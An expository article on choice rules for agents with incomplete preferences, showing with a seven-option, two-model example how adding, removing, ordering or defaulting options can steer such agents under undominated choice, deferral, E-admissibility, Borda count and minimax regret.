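# How the choice and order of options steer agents with incomplete preferences

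## Agents that move only when every model agrees

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good. Standard decision theory excludes such agents through its completeness axiom, which requires an agent to have a preference or be indifferent between any two options. The usual model of an agent maximising a single utility function depends on this axiom, since the utilities of any two options are either equal or one is higher. Real agents often violate it. A person may be unable to rank two careers. A committee that needs unanimity will leave many proposals unranked, and so will a machine that scores plans by several standards, unless its designers also specify how to weigh those standards against each other.

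An agent may have to choose an option even when its preferences don't determine which one. Its choice then depends on factors such as which options were available, which came first, and what it already had. Another party often controls at least some of these factors. That party can sometimes steer the agent to a particular option, without deceiving it or changing what it values, by adding or withholding an option, setting what happens if the agent does nothing, or choosing the order. How much steering is possible depends on the agent's choice rule, and similar-looking rules differ considerably in how much they allow.

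### How unanimity leaves gaps

These agents judge options by several scoring functions, called models. A model may represent a moral theory, an estimate of probabilities or a single value such as cost. The agent considers one option better than another only when every model scores it higher. When the models rank two options differently, the agent has no preference between them.

Economists arrived at this structure by starting from the axioms of utility theory and asking what survives without completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, rejected the axiom both as a standard of rationality and as a description of behaviour, and adapted John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theory to agents that cannot compare every pair of options. In his theory, a single utility function gives x a higher number than y whenever the agent prefers x to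 y, but x can also get the higher number when the agent does not prefer it. Aumann (1964), a correction under the same title, withdrew one theorem as false in general but showed that it holds when finitely many linear functions define the preference order, as they do for an agent with a handful of models. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, replaced the single function with a set of functions. If an agent satisfies the other standard axioms and the space of prizes is mathematically well behaved, some such set represents its preferences completely, including the gaps. The agent ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every function in the set does, so unanimity among models follows from the axioms and does not have to be assumed separately.

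The best-known version concerns beliefs. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), which had circulated since 1986, starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens, and the agent's estimates of the chance run from 0.3 to 0.6. The agent will buy the ticket below 30 cents, sell it above 60, and do neither at prices in between. An agent with the single estimate 0.45 would buy at 44 cents and sell at 46. Bewley thought the wide gap was realistic, because people constantly disagree over decisions but seldom bet with each other about them. In his theory, two people who disagree will bet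 only if one person's lowest probability for the event is higher than the other's highest.

The gaps can also come from values. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes, where an agent has one probability distribution and several utility functions. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, a survey by Cailloux and Destercke (2017), adds a source outside the agent. An adviser who has seen only a few of a client's choices can list all the preference models that fit them, and treat one option as "necessarily preferred" to another when every model on the list ranks them in that order. The client may have definite preferences, but the adviser does not know them and so, when acting for the client, behaves like an agent with gaps. Some gaps may also be there by design, as in a proposal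 for AI agents that *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* works out formally. Under this proposal, an agent does not mind shifting probability between courses of events in which it shuts down at different times.

People have long disputed whether a rational agent may have gaps in its preferences. Bewley defends such gaps using a modest notion of rationality, on which a rational person does the best she can, with reason and the available information, to further her own interests and values. Her preferences guide her where she has them, and an erratic choice elsewhere defeats none of her purposes. Bales, Cohen and Handfield add, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, that no finite agent can keep coherent preferences over the infinitely many possible outcomes of its actions, and that a theory meant for finite agents should not demand what they cannot do. That argument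 shows that some gaps are excusable, but it gives no reason to welcome a gap between two options that the agent has in front of it and has thought about, which is the kind of gap that matters for steering.

### Seven options and two models

In a small numerical example, an agent has two models and faces some or all of seven options. Option x *dominates* option y when no model scores x lower than y and at least one scores it higher. Two options are *incomparable* when one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher.

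| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| a⁺ | 9 | 3 | a, a⁻, s |
| a | 8 | 3 | a⁻, s |
| a⁻ | 7 | 2 | s |
| b⁺ | 4 | 9 | b, s |
| b | 4 | 8 | s |
| c | 5 | 5 | s |
| s | 2 | 2 | nothing |

Option a scores well on the first model, b scores well on the second, and c falls in the middle. The options a⁺ and b⁺ are slightly better versions of a and b, a⁻ is a slightly worse version of a, and s is a poor outcome that will mostly serve as the default, which the agent gets if it chooses nothing else. Seven options make 21 pairs. Ten are comparable, because a⁺ dominates a, both dominate a⁻, b⁺ dominates b, and all six other options dominate s. The remaining eleven are incomparable, and each pairs options from different families (the a's, the b's, or c alone).

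Only the order of the scores within each model matters. The first model's 8 for a and the second model's 8 for b have no common unit, and doubling every score in the first column would not change the last column. But the treatment of ties does make a difference. Bewley requires a strictly higher value under every distribution, so a⁺ would not beat a by that standard, because both score 3 in the second model. The definition used here allows a tie in one model.

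### A gap is not a tie

The agent has no preference between a and b, but it does not find them equally good. The usual way to tell the difference is to improve one option slightly. If a and b were equally good, anything better than a would also be better than b. But a⁺ is better than a and still does not dominate b, because a⁺ scores 3 under the second model and b scores 8. The agent therefore has no preference between a⁺ and b either.

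An agent that has an exchange rate between the models behaves differently. If it gives the first model a weight of 5/9 and the second 4/9, a and b both total 52/9, about 5.8, so it is indifferent between them. Replacing a with a⁺ raises the total to 57/9, about 6.3, so the agent prefers a⁺ to b. Any small improvement to one option breaks a tie for an agent with complete preferences, whereas small changes to either option don't settle the choice for an agent that needs unanimity.

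Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, a name due to Ruth Chang. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument to a hint in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a version that Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. In the standard illustration, from Joseph Raz, a person must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would still not be the better choice. Bales and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The picnic is worse at the higher fare, but the person is still not required to choose bowling.

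Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves about value in general. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that it cannot separate incomparability from vagueness. Perhaps "better than" has no sharp boundary in these cases, just as "bald" has none. Others hold that one career is better and the person does not know which. Chang herself accepts that neither is better and that they are not equal, but argues that they stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls being on a par. These doubts hardly apply to an agent that consists of its models, since comparing two rows of a table shows whether a⁺ dominates b. They do apply when someone infers a gap from what a person says or does, because the models are then a reconstruction.

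A pattern of choices can tell an observer more than a single choice about whether an agent's preferences are incomplete. Bewley thought that choices alone could not reveal this, because someone who picks x over y either will or will not accept a small bribe to switch, and either response looks like an ordinary preference. A single choice does tell an observer very little, since an agent that takes b over a⁺ may just like b better. But suppose the agent takes a over b on one occasion and b over a⁺ on another, and always takes a⁺ over a. Complete and stable preferences could not produce this pattern. The first two choices would make a at least as good as b, and b at least as good as a⁺, so a would be at least as good as a⁺, which contradicts the third. *Indifference or indecisiveness* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) develops a theory of choice on the principle that observed choices may distinguish indifference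 from indecisiveness. The inference still requires the assumption that the agent's tastes did not change between observations.

Genuine indifference is also common, so the lack of a strict preference does not always mean that preferences are incomplete. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 laboratory subjects choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of paired gift cards. A subject who picked everything on the menu that later counted for payment got one of its items at random, which leaves a truly indifferent person no worse off. The choices of 100 subjects matched those of a utility maximiser if up to 15 of the 50 decisions were treated as mistakes, and for 83 of these subjects the best-fitting preferences contained at least one genuine tie. Some of the supposed mistakes, however, may have reflected incomplete preferences.

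### Three rules for choosing

Incomplete preferences do not by themselves determine how an agent chooses. Three rules turn them into a way of choosing, and they lead to different choices even on very simple menus (a menu is the set of options the agent sees at one time).

*Undominated choice* is the most permissive rule. It lets the agent take any option that nothing else on the menu dominates. Gerasimou (2012) regards it as the canonical model of choice with incomplete preferences in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*. From the menu {a, b, c}, the agent may take any of the three. From all seven options, it may take a⁺, b⁺ or c.

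When three options are acceptable, the agent needs a selection step, a way to choose one of them. It might take the first on the list, toss a coin, use one model to break the deadlock, or fall back on a weighted sum. These methods lead to different choices. In {a, b, c}, a weighted sum picks a when the first model's weight is above 5/9 and b when it is below. No weight makes it pick c. If the scores are expected values, a fair coin toss between a and b is worth (6, 5.5), which dominates c. Bewley lets his decision makers randomise over plans, so they would rule out c. Here c remains acceptable because the menu contains only the seven options, with no gambles over them.

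The models' agreement cannot determine which undominated option the agent selects, because the models do not agree on how to rank those options. Bewley acknowledges that nobody can therefore predict such an agent's decisions from its preferences. His theory identifies the undominated options but allows the agent to choose any of them. An outsider who knows how the agent selects among them, for example by taking whichever comes first, can predict the choice and may be able to control it.

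The *default-keeping rule* partly fills this gap by having the agent stay with its default or current option unless another option dominates it. This is Bewley's assumption of inertia, which he considered the new element in his paper. When offered {a, b, c}, an agent that already has one of the three keeps it. An agent that starts with a⁻ moves to a, the only one of the three that dominates a⁻. If the default is s, all three options are improvements, so the rule requires the agent to leave s but doesn't determine which option it takes, and the selection step is needed again. Gerasimou's formulation adds that the agent should move only to an undominated option. Otherwise an agent leaving s could stop at a⁻ even when a is available.

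The agent's behaviour depends heavily on what counts as the default, and Bewley gives three accounts of it. In the first, the default is the plan the agent was following when a new opportunity took it by surprise, and the agent changes the plan only for one that dominates it in the new situation. In the second, the agent foresees that opportunities will come but can recognise each as new, and it uses one only if doing so is better than passing it up under all its probability distributions. Bewley proves that an undominated plan with this property exists if the opportunities are suitably independent of one another. In the third, looser account, nobody can plan a whole life, so people make approximate plans and drop them only for a clear improvement. None of these accounts treats the default as simply whatever a seller has written into a form. Bewley also states explicitly that inertia does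 not follow from rationality. It is an extra assumption that a rational agent may satisfy, and an agent that switched from b to a on a whim would not be irrational.

The *deferral rule* is the most demanding. An agent following it chooses an option only if that option dominates every other one on the menu, and otherwise chooses nothing. The agent takes a from {a, a⁻}, but takes nothing from {a, b}, {a, b, c}, or the menu of all seven options.

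| Menu and default | Undominated choice | Default-keeping rule | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, a⁻}, default s | a | a | a |
| {a, b, c}, default s | a, b or c | a, b or c | nothing, so s |
| {a, b, c}, default b | a, b or c | b | nothing, so b |
| {a, b, c}, default a⁻ | a, b or c | a | nothing, so a⁻ |

The second row shows how much an agent can lose by deferring. All the agent's models agree that every option on the menu dominates s, but the agent still ends up with s because the models disagree about which option is best. Deferring may be sensible as a way to get more time to think, but it is hard to defend if the offer lapses.

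Deferral and status quo bias both leave things as they were, but Gerasimou distinguishes them with an example about insurance. A consumer who stays uninsured because she cannot decide between two policies is deferring, since she never compared either policy with being uninsured. A consumer who already holds one of the policies, compares it with the other and keeps it may be showing status quo bias. For the same reason, Gerasimou warns against treating "nothing" as another option on the menu. A deferring agent takes a over nothing when the menu is {a, a⁻}, and nothing over a when it is {a, b}. If these choices were read as preferences, a would be both better and worse than nothing. In fact, the agent has strictly followed its incomplete preferences, which rank a above a⁻ but do not rank a against b. Its failure to choose from {a, b} does not show that it favours the status quo.

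### Suppliers and their four moves

Few agents decide which options they are offered. Shops choose what to stock, and websites choose what to show at the top of the page. An employer chooses the pension plan that a new recruit gets if she never fills in the form. On a committee, the options are set by the chair, or by whoever drafts the agenda and words the motion that stands if nothing passes. An AI agent gets its options from the people who wrote its tools and the operators of the services it searches, such as an online marketplace where it shops for its user. We call any such party the supplier. A supplier need not be hostile or even think about the order of the options, since even an alphabetical list puts some options before others.

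The supplier can change the menu in four ways. It can add an option, for instance by putting a⁻ on a menu that held only a and b. It can remove an option, for instance by never mentioning b. It can set the default, so that the agent has c unless it asks for something else. And it can choose the order of the options, either in a list that the agent sees whole or in a series of offers that arrive one at a time. None of these changes any of the fourteen scores in the table of options, so if the agent's choice changes, it is because of how its rule responds to the menu.

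That separates the four moves from two more familiar kinds of influence. A supplier may change the agent's information. If it reports a fault in b, truly or falsely, and the second model's score for b drops from 8 to 2, then a dominates b and the gap has closed. A supplier may also change the models themselves, by persuading the agent or, if the agent is a machine, by retraining it. An agent that gives up its second model ranks a over c over b and has no gaps left to exploit. Changes in wording also belong with these kinds of influence. Cailloux and Destercke repeat an old example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which the credit-card lobby reportedly insisted that shops call the difference between card and cash prices a cash discount rather than a credit surcharge. The prices are the same under either label, so any effect the label has is on how customers score them.

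Changing the menu can also give an agent information that changes its scores. A diner may learn something about a restaurant from the other dishes on the menu, and a shopper may suspect that a shop puts its worst bargain in the window. Holding all fourteen scores fixed excludes this effect from the example.

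## What the set of undominated options does when the menu changes

With the scores fixed, a supplier can influence an agent that follows undominated choice only by changing which options are undominated or which of them the selection step picks. The selection step can be almost anything, but the scores determine which options on a menu are undominated, so we can prove how adding or removing an option changes that set. C(A) denotes the set of undominated options on a menu A. In the example, C({a, b, c}) is {a, b, c}, and C of all seven options is {a⁺, b⁺, c}.

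Choice theorists study sets of undominated options through consistency conditions, which link what an agent may take from one menu to what it may take from another. The economist Amartya Sen labelled several of these conditions with Greek letters in 1971. *Choice functions and hard choices* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2021) restates them for agents that sometimes choose nothing.

### Shrinking and merging menus

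*Contraction* (Sen's alpha) requires that if x ∈ C(A) and B ⊆ A contains x, then x ∈ C(B). The set of undominated options satisfies this because any option in B that dominated x would also be in A. For example, option c is undominated among all seven options, so it is undominated on every smaller menu that includes it. Contraction also means that a supplier can't make an unacceptable option acceptable by adding options to the menu. If the menu is {a, a⁻}, no addition can make a⁻ acceptable, but removing a will.

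*Expansion*, or Sen's gamma, requires that if x ∈ C(A) and x ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A ∪ B). Option c is undominated in {a, c} and in {b, c}, so it is also undominated in {a, b, c}, because any option that dominated it there would also be in one of the smaller menus.

Together the two conditions imply that x is acceptable on a menu exactly when it is acceptable in a pairwise choice against each other option on the menu. Thomas Schwartz proved in 1976 that they come close to defining this kind of choice. As Gerasimou states the theorem, a rule that makes at least one option acceptable on every menu satisfies contraction and expansion if and only if there is an acyclic preference relation for which C(A) always contains exactly the options in A to which the agent prefers nothing else in A. A relation is acyclic when no chain of preferences leads back to its start, as x over y, y over z and z over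 x would.

We can recover the agent's preferences from its choices by defining it to prefer x to y when it would take only x from {x, y}. If x is in C(A), then by contraction x is in C({x, y}) for every other y in A, so the agent prefers none of them to x. Conversely, if the agent prefers no option in A to x, then x is in C({x, y}) for every other y in A, and repeated use of expansion shows that x is in C(A). The preferences can't form a cycle, because on a menu of just the options in the cycle, the agent would prefer some other option to each one, and nothing would be acceptable.

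The requirement that something is always acceptable rules out the deferral rule. That rule satisfies contraction and expansion, but it takes nothing from {a, b}, so it can take neither a nor b from any larger menu that holds both. Van Hees and colleagues cite a 1995 theorem by Mark Aizerman and Fuad Aleskerov that covers both deferral and undominated choice. Under the theorem, a rule satisfies contraction and expansion exactly when the options it accepts from a menu are those it would accept in a pair with every other option on the menu. Agents that defer and agents that follow undominated choice differ only in what they do with an incomparable pair.

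### Dominated decoys

A decoy is an option that a supplier adds to change the choice among the others, without expecting anyone to take it. It is usually a slightly worse version of the option the supplier wants chosen, as a⁻ is of a. Adding a⁻ to {a, b} doesn't change which options are undominated, and the same is true of adding any dominated decoy to any menu.

Let t be an option on menu A, and let d be a decoy that t dominates. Then C(A ∪ {d}) = C(A). The decoy is not in the new set, because t dominates it. By contraction, no option that was unacceptable before can become acceptable. An option x in C(A) could drop out only if d dominated it. But t dominates d, so t would then dominate x too, and x would not have been in C(A). The set stays the same however many such decoys the supplier adds.

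Any effect of a dominated decoy on this agent must therefore come through the selection step or the default. In people, the attraction effect is the tendency to choose an option more often once a slightly worse version of it joins the menu. Gerasimou points out that Schwartz's model cannot produce this effect. His own model does so by adding a step that favours undominated options that dominate another option on the menu. A supplier can also steer a default-keeping agent to a by making a⁻ the default.

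The *Aizerman condition* describes the same stability when options leave the menu. If C(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then C(B) ⊆ C(A), so removing unacceptable options does not make any others acceptable. Contraction gives the reverse inclusion, so the two sets are equal. From the menu of all seven options, a supplier can remove any or all of a, a⁻, b and s, and the acceptable options will still be a⁺, b⁺ and c, which change only if the supplier removes one of those three.

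These results require transitive preferences, which Schwartz's theorem does not guarantee. Agreement among models is always transitive, but the preferences of an agent that ignores small differences may not be. Suppose the agent ignores one-point differences, and three options score (6, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 4). It prefers the first to the second, since a gain of two points counts and a loss of one does not. It prefers the second to the third for the same reason. Between the first and the third, the gain is four points and the loss is two, so it has no preference and may take either when only those two are available. If the supplier then adds (4, 3) as a decoy, which the agent would never take when (6, 2) is available, the undominated set shrinks to (6, 2) alone, because the agent prefers (4, 3) to (2, 4).

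Something similar can happen when an agent counts conflicting options as equal. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, describes a teacher who grades pupils with ranges and treats overlapping ranges as equal. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Bradley proposes a rule, strong maximality, under which an option is unacceptable if a chain of indifference links it to something that another option beats. If only Ann and Carol are available, either is acceptable. If Bob is also available, Carol is unacceptable, because she ranks equally with Bob and Ann beats him.

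Bradley proves that his rule selects the same options as undominated choice whenever the underlying preferences, including indifference, are transitive. This condition holds if an agent treats two options as equal only when every model scores them equally. An agent's immunity to dominated decoys therefore depends on how its designers treat near-ties, and a seemingly harmless rounding rule could remove it.

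### Adding a better option

Adding an option that dominates a member of the undominated set removes that member. If b⁺ is added to the menu {a, b}, where both options are undominated, b drops out because b⁺ dominates it, but a stays. This violates Sen's *beta*, which requires that if two options are both acceptable on one menu, then on any larger menu containing it, either both are acceptable or neither is. In symbols, if x and y are both in C(A) and A ⊆ B, then x ∈ C(B) if and only if y ∈ C(B).

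Beta is reasonable for an agent that accepts two options because they are equally good. For the agent that weights the first model at 5/9, a and b tie, so adding b⁺ removes both. An agent that needs unanimity accepts a and b only because it finds nothing better than either. It finds b⁺ better than b but not better than a, so adding b⁺ removes only b. This is the small-improvement argument applied to menus instead of judgments. In the standard theory, where every menu has an acceptable option, contraction and beta together imply complete and transitive preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences that satisfies contraction must therefore violate beta on some menus, which Richard Bradley considers entirely proper.

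In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley describes a traveller who cannot compare two holidays, scuba diving and a safari, even when one of them comes with an extra $50 of spending money. If the menu lists both holidays with and without the money, the traveller may choose either holiday with the money but neither without it. If the menu offers the money only with the safari, the traveller may choose scuba diving without the money or the safari with it.

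This makes it hard for a supplier that wants to sell a to eliminate b by adding options. Only an option that dominates b, such as b⁺, will eliminate it, and the agent is then free to choose b⁺ instead of a.

### Splitting the menu

Many choices come in rounds. A hiring committee shortlists from each pile of applications and then compares the shortlists. Charles Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied rules for which the division into rounds makes no difference. A rule is *path independent* when

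C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

for all menus A and B. Take the seven options in two piles, {a⁺, a, c} and {a⁻, b⁺, b, s}. The first pile yields a⁺ and c. The second yields b⁺ and a⁻, since nothing there dominates a⁻. When the four survivors meet, a⁺ eliminates a⁻ and leaves a⁺, b⁺ and c, the same set as before. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, a 2011 paper, proves the property for every strict partial order, which includes dominance.

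Path independence also follows from contraction and the Aizerman condition. By contraction, every option in C(A ∪ B) survives its own round, so the rounds discard only options that are unacceptable on the full menu. By the Aizerman condition, removing those options does not change the set of acceptable options. The two conditions together are equivalent to path independence.

The deferral rule is not path independent. A deferring agent that sees {a, b, a⁻} takes nothing. If it sees {a, b} first and then a⁻ alone, it takes nothing from the first menu but then takes a⁻, which is worse than the a it passed up. Undominated choice avoids this result only if the agent carries its whole set of acceptable options forward. A rule that keeps just one option each time is path independent only if it follows a single complete ranking.

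The Soviet researchers Mark Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski found what all path-independent rules have in common. Danilov and Koshevoy, in *Mathematics of Plott choice functions*, state and prove their theorem: a rule that always finds something acceptable is path independent if and only if there is a list of complete rankings, without ties, such that C(A) consists of the top option in A under each ranking. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) uses the name "maximizer-collecting" for such rules. In the example, three rankings are enough:

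- a⁺, a, a⁻, c, b⁺, b, s
- b⁺, b, c, a⁺, a, a⁻, s
- c, a⁺, a, a⁻, b⁺, b, s

The first ranking follows model 1 and the second follows model 2, with dominance breaking ties. On any menu, the best available a ranks highest in the first, the best available b in the second, and c, if present, in the third. Yet the third ranking corresponds to neither model. The theorem guarantees that suitable rankings exist, but not that the agent has any reason to hold them.

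Path independence also allows rules that no pairwise comparison could produce. Danilov and Koshevoy mention the rule of keeping the best k options in one ranking. An agent that ranks by model 1 and keeps two options will keep b from {a, b} and from {b, c}, but will keep only a and c from {a, b, c}, which violates expansion. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) cites Aizerman's result that a rule satisfying both expansion and the conditions for path independence must be undominated choice under a transitive preference.

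The same paper links path independence to random selection. Suppose an agent picks from {a, b, c} with equal chances, and the supplier adds a new option that scores (8, 5). The new option dominates both a and c, so only it and b remain acceptable, and the supplier has raised the chance of b from a third to a half. Fixed but unequal weights can prevent this. Suppose the options are ranked so that each is above any it dominates, and each has twice the weight of the one below it. The new option then outweighs a and c combined, so the chance of b cannot rise. For rules that accept whatever is undominated under some preference relation, *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* proves that weights that prevent such increases exist exactly when the rule is path independent. For other rules, path independence is still necessary but not always sufficient.

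### Undominated, but best under no weighting

Option c is in the set because neither a nor b beats it on every model. It does not have to be the best option under any weighting of the models, and here it never is. Let w be the weight on model 1 and 1 − w the weight on model 2. Then a scores 3 + 5w, b scores 8 − 4w, and c scores 5 whatever the weight. Option c scores at least as high as a only when w is at most 0.4, and at least as high as b only when w is at least 0.75, so no weight satisfies both conditions. Even at w = 5/9, where the better of a and b is at its lowest, c trails by 7/9 of a point.

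The philosopher Isaac Levi would exclude c. His rule, *E-admissibility*, accepts an option only if it is best under at least one weighting (in his setting, under at least one probability distribution in the agent's set). The statistician Peter Walley favored a more permissive rule, *maximality*, which corresponds to undominated choice. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) states the difference as the order of two quantifiers. Maximality requires that, for every rival, there is a weighting under which the option does at least as well, and this weighting may differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single weighting under which the option does at least as well as every rival. Both weights must be positive here, because with no weight on model 1, option a would tie with a⁺, which dominates it.

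Every E-admissible option is then undominated, but Levi's rule does not come from any ranking of pairs. It accepts c from {a, c} and from {b, c} but rejects it from {a, b, c}, which violates expansion. A supplier can therefore get c rejected from {b, c} by adding a, even though a does not dominate c. This would not work under undominated choice. Adding a dominated decoy still has no effect on which other options are accepted, because the decoy scores below some other option at every positive weighting, so it is never best and cannot displace the option that is. The table compares the two rules with a fixed weighting and with deferral.

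| Condition | Undominated choice | E-admissibility | One fixed weighting | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something always acceptable | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Contraction (alpha) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expansion (gamma) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Beta | no | no | yes | yes |
| Aizerman condition | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Path independence | yes | yes | yes | no |

The deferral rule satisfies beta trivially, since it never accepts two different options together.

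Levi's rule also requires more information from the models, because weighted sums depend on the spacing of the scores, not just their order. If model 1 scored c at 6.8 instead of 5, it would still rank the seven options in the same order, but c would now have a higher weighted sum than both a and b at weights between about 0.52 and 0.62. The spacing is meaningful when the scores are expected values. But if a model is a moral theory that only ranks outcomes, the question of whether c is E-admissible may have no answer.

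Where spacing is meaningful, a lottery can make undominated choice and E-admissibility agree about c. The fair coin toss between a and b, worth (6, 5.5), dominates c, and so does any lottery between them with a 25% to 60% chance of a. If the supplier puts the coin toss on the menu, undominated choice rejects c too. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues credit Walley with the general result that the two rules agree once the menu includes every lottery over its options, provided that the set of probabilities is closed. They extend this to open sets when finitely many options generate the menu, and construct a set that is neither open nor closed for which the rules still differ. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) derives E-admissibility from axioms. The axiom that singles it out is "mixingness", which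 in effect means that adding lotteries over existing options gives no new grounds for rejecting any of them. Undominated choice violates this axiom because it rejects c only after the coin toss is added.

It is harder to say whether an agent should keep c when no lottery is available. Schervish and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which two bets pay 1 in opposite states of the world, a third option pays 0.4 for certain, and the probability of either state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. All three are undominated, and E-admissibility rejects only the certain 0.4. A cautious rule that maximises the lowest expected value chooses the certain 0.4, because either bet might have an expected value of only 0.25. In the table of seven options, c also has the best worst score among a, b and c, if the two models share a scale. An agent that values such a guarantee therefore has a reason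 to keep c on its list, but it must then accept that a supplier can remove c by offering to toss a coin.

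## Adding options: decoys, extremes and near-duplicates

A dominated decoy can affect an agent that follows undominated choice only through the agent's selection step. Many sensible-looking selection steps allow this, because they compare each option with the rest of the menu. For example, an agent may count how many other options each option beats, or measure how far each falls short of the best available score. Different selection steps are sensitive to different additions, so a decoy that sways one agent may have no effect on another.

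### Dominated decoys

Gerasimou's model includes a *partial dominance* step. The agent takes an option only if nothing on the menu dominates it and it dominates at least one other option. If no option on the menu dominates another, the agent may take any of them, so it may take either option from {a, b}. Once the supplier adds a⁻, only a meets both conditions, since a dominates a⁻ and b dominates nothing.

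One decoy is enough, however small the gap between a and a⁻, but it only settles choices that the models left open. The supplier can't use it to get the agent to take a dominated option, because one of the axioms behind the rule requires that an agent that takes only x from {x, y} never takes y when x is available.

Partial dominance lacks the stability of undominated choice. Option b is acceptable in {a, b} and in {b, a⁻} but not in {a, b, a⁻}, which violates expansion. Removing a⁻, which the agent would never take from this menu, makes b acceptable again, which violates the Aizerman condition. Adding another option can cancel the decoy's effect. If a rival supplier adds a slightly worse version of b, scoring (3, 7), then b also dominates an option and becomes acceptable again. Adding the poor option s also restores b, because both a and b dominate s. An agent that always counted s among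 its options would therefore ignore a⁻.

The agent may also be free to choose nothing. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* (Gerasimou, 2015) studies an agent that does this when no option on the menu dominates another. It chooses nothing from {a, b}, but adding the decoy a⁻ leads it to choose a. Under the stricter deferral rule, the agent would still choose nothing, because a does not dominate b.

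The *Borda count*, a voting method, responds to the same decoy without testing for dominance. Each model ranks the options on the menu and gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. In {a, b}, each option has one point. When a⁻ is added, model 1 ranks a first, a⁻ second and b third, while model 2 ranks b first, a second and a⁻ third. Option a now has 3 points, b has 2 and a⁻ has 1. Option a gains a point from each model because both rank it above a⁻, while b gains a point only from model 2.

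With the Borda count, a supplier can overcome a bias against its product by adding more decoys. Suppose the agent multiplies model 2's points by four, so that b beats a by 4 points to 1. The supplier of a then adds k decoys that a dominates. Each decoy ranks above b under model 1 and below b under model 2, so a gets 5k + 1 points and b gets 4k + 4. Three decoys produce a tie, and a fourth puts a ahead by 21 to 20.

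A rule's response to decoys depends on whether it uses whole rankings or only first places. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, compare two rules for an agent that pays limited attention to each attribute of a product. The first credits an option for its rank on every attribute, much as the Borda count does, and can produce the attraction effect. The second credits an option only for ranking first. Under this rule, adding an option never raises another option's chance of being chosen unless the relevant attributes also change. In the example, a⁻ comes first under neither model, so a count of first places would ignore it.

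Another common step uses the menu to put the models' scores on the same scale. Under each model, the agent sets the lowest score on the menu to 0 and the highest to 1, scales the others in proportion, and adds each option's results across the models. In {a, b}, each option totals 1. Adding a⁻ lowers model 2's minimum from 3 to 2, so a's score of 3 becomes 1/6 instead of 0, and a totals 1.17 against 1.00 for b.

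This step depends on the decoy's position, not on whether an option dominates it. A decoy scoring (6, 3) is worse than a but falls inside both ranges, so a and b stay tied, although partial dominance would pick a. By contrast, adding s stretches both ranges and leaves b ahead by 1.33 to 1.17, even though both options dominate s. One decoy can also have the same effect as many if it is bad enough. If the agent again multiplies model 2's contribution by four, a decoy scoring (7, −13) puts a narrowly ahead of b.

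Two theories explain the attraction effect in other ways. *Reason-Based Choice* (Geoffroy de Clippel and Kfir Eliaz, 2012) treats the choice as a bargain between two rankings of the options. Each ranking has a set of acceptable options, which starts with its top option and expands one rank at a time until the two sets overlap. In {a, b, a⁻}, model 1 ranks a first and a⁻ second, while model 2 ranks b first and a second, so a is chosen. Without the decoy a⁻, both sets contain a and b after the second step, so either can be chosen.

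Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella proposed a different account in *Revealed (P)reference Theory* (2015). Their agent has a single utility function but sometimes takes an option on the menu as a reference point, and then considers only options at least as good as the reference on every criterion. Suppose the utility function is the sum of the two scores, so the agent chooses b (12) over a (11). If a⁻ joins the menu and becomes the reference, the agent rules out b, because b scores 4 under model 1 and a⁻ scores 7, and chooses a instead. A supplier who wanted to use this effect would have to know which option will become the reference, but in this theory the reference is inferred from the agent's choices.

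### Extreme options

Adding a dominated decoy doesn't change the choice of an agent that uses *minimax regret*, but adding other options can. An option's regret under a model is the best score on the menu under that model minus the option's own score. The agent picks the option whose larger regret across the two models is smallest. The next table gives the regrets under models 1 and 2, with a new option e that scores (12, 0).

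| Menu | Best scores | a | b | c | e | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | 8, 5 | 0, 2 | – | 3, 0 | – | a |
| {b, c} | 5, 8 | – | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | – | b |
| {a, b, c} | 8, 8 | 0, 5 | 4, 0 | 3, 3 | – | c |
| {a, b} | 8, 8 | 0, 5 | 4, 0 | – | – | b |
| {a, b, e} | 12, 8 | 4, 5 | 8, 0 | – | 0, 8 | a |

Option c loses to a and to b in pairwise choices but wins when all three are available, which is a compromise effect. Adding b to {a, c} raises the best score under model 2 from 5 to 8, so a's maximum regret rises from 2 to 5, while c's stays at 3. The switch from a to c violates contraction, which undominated choice satisfies.

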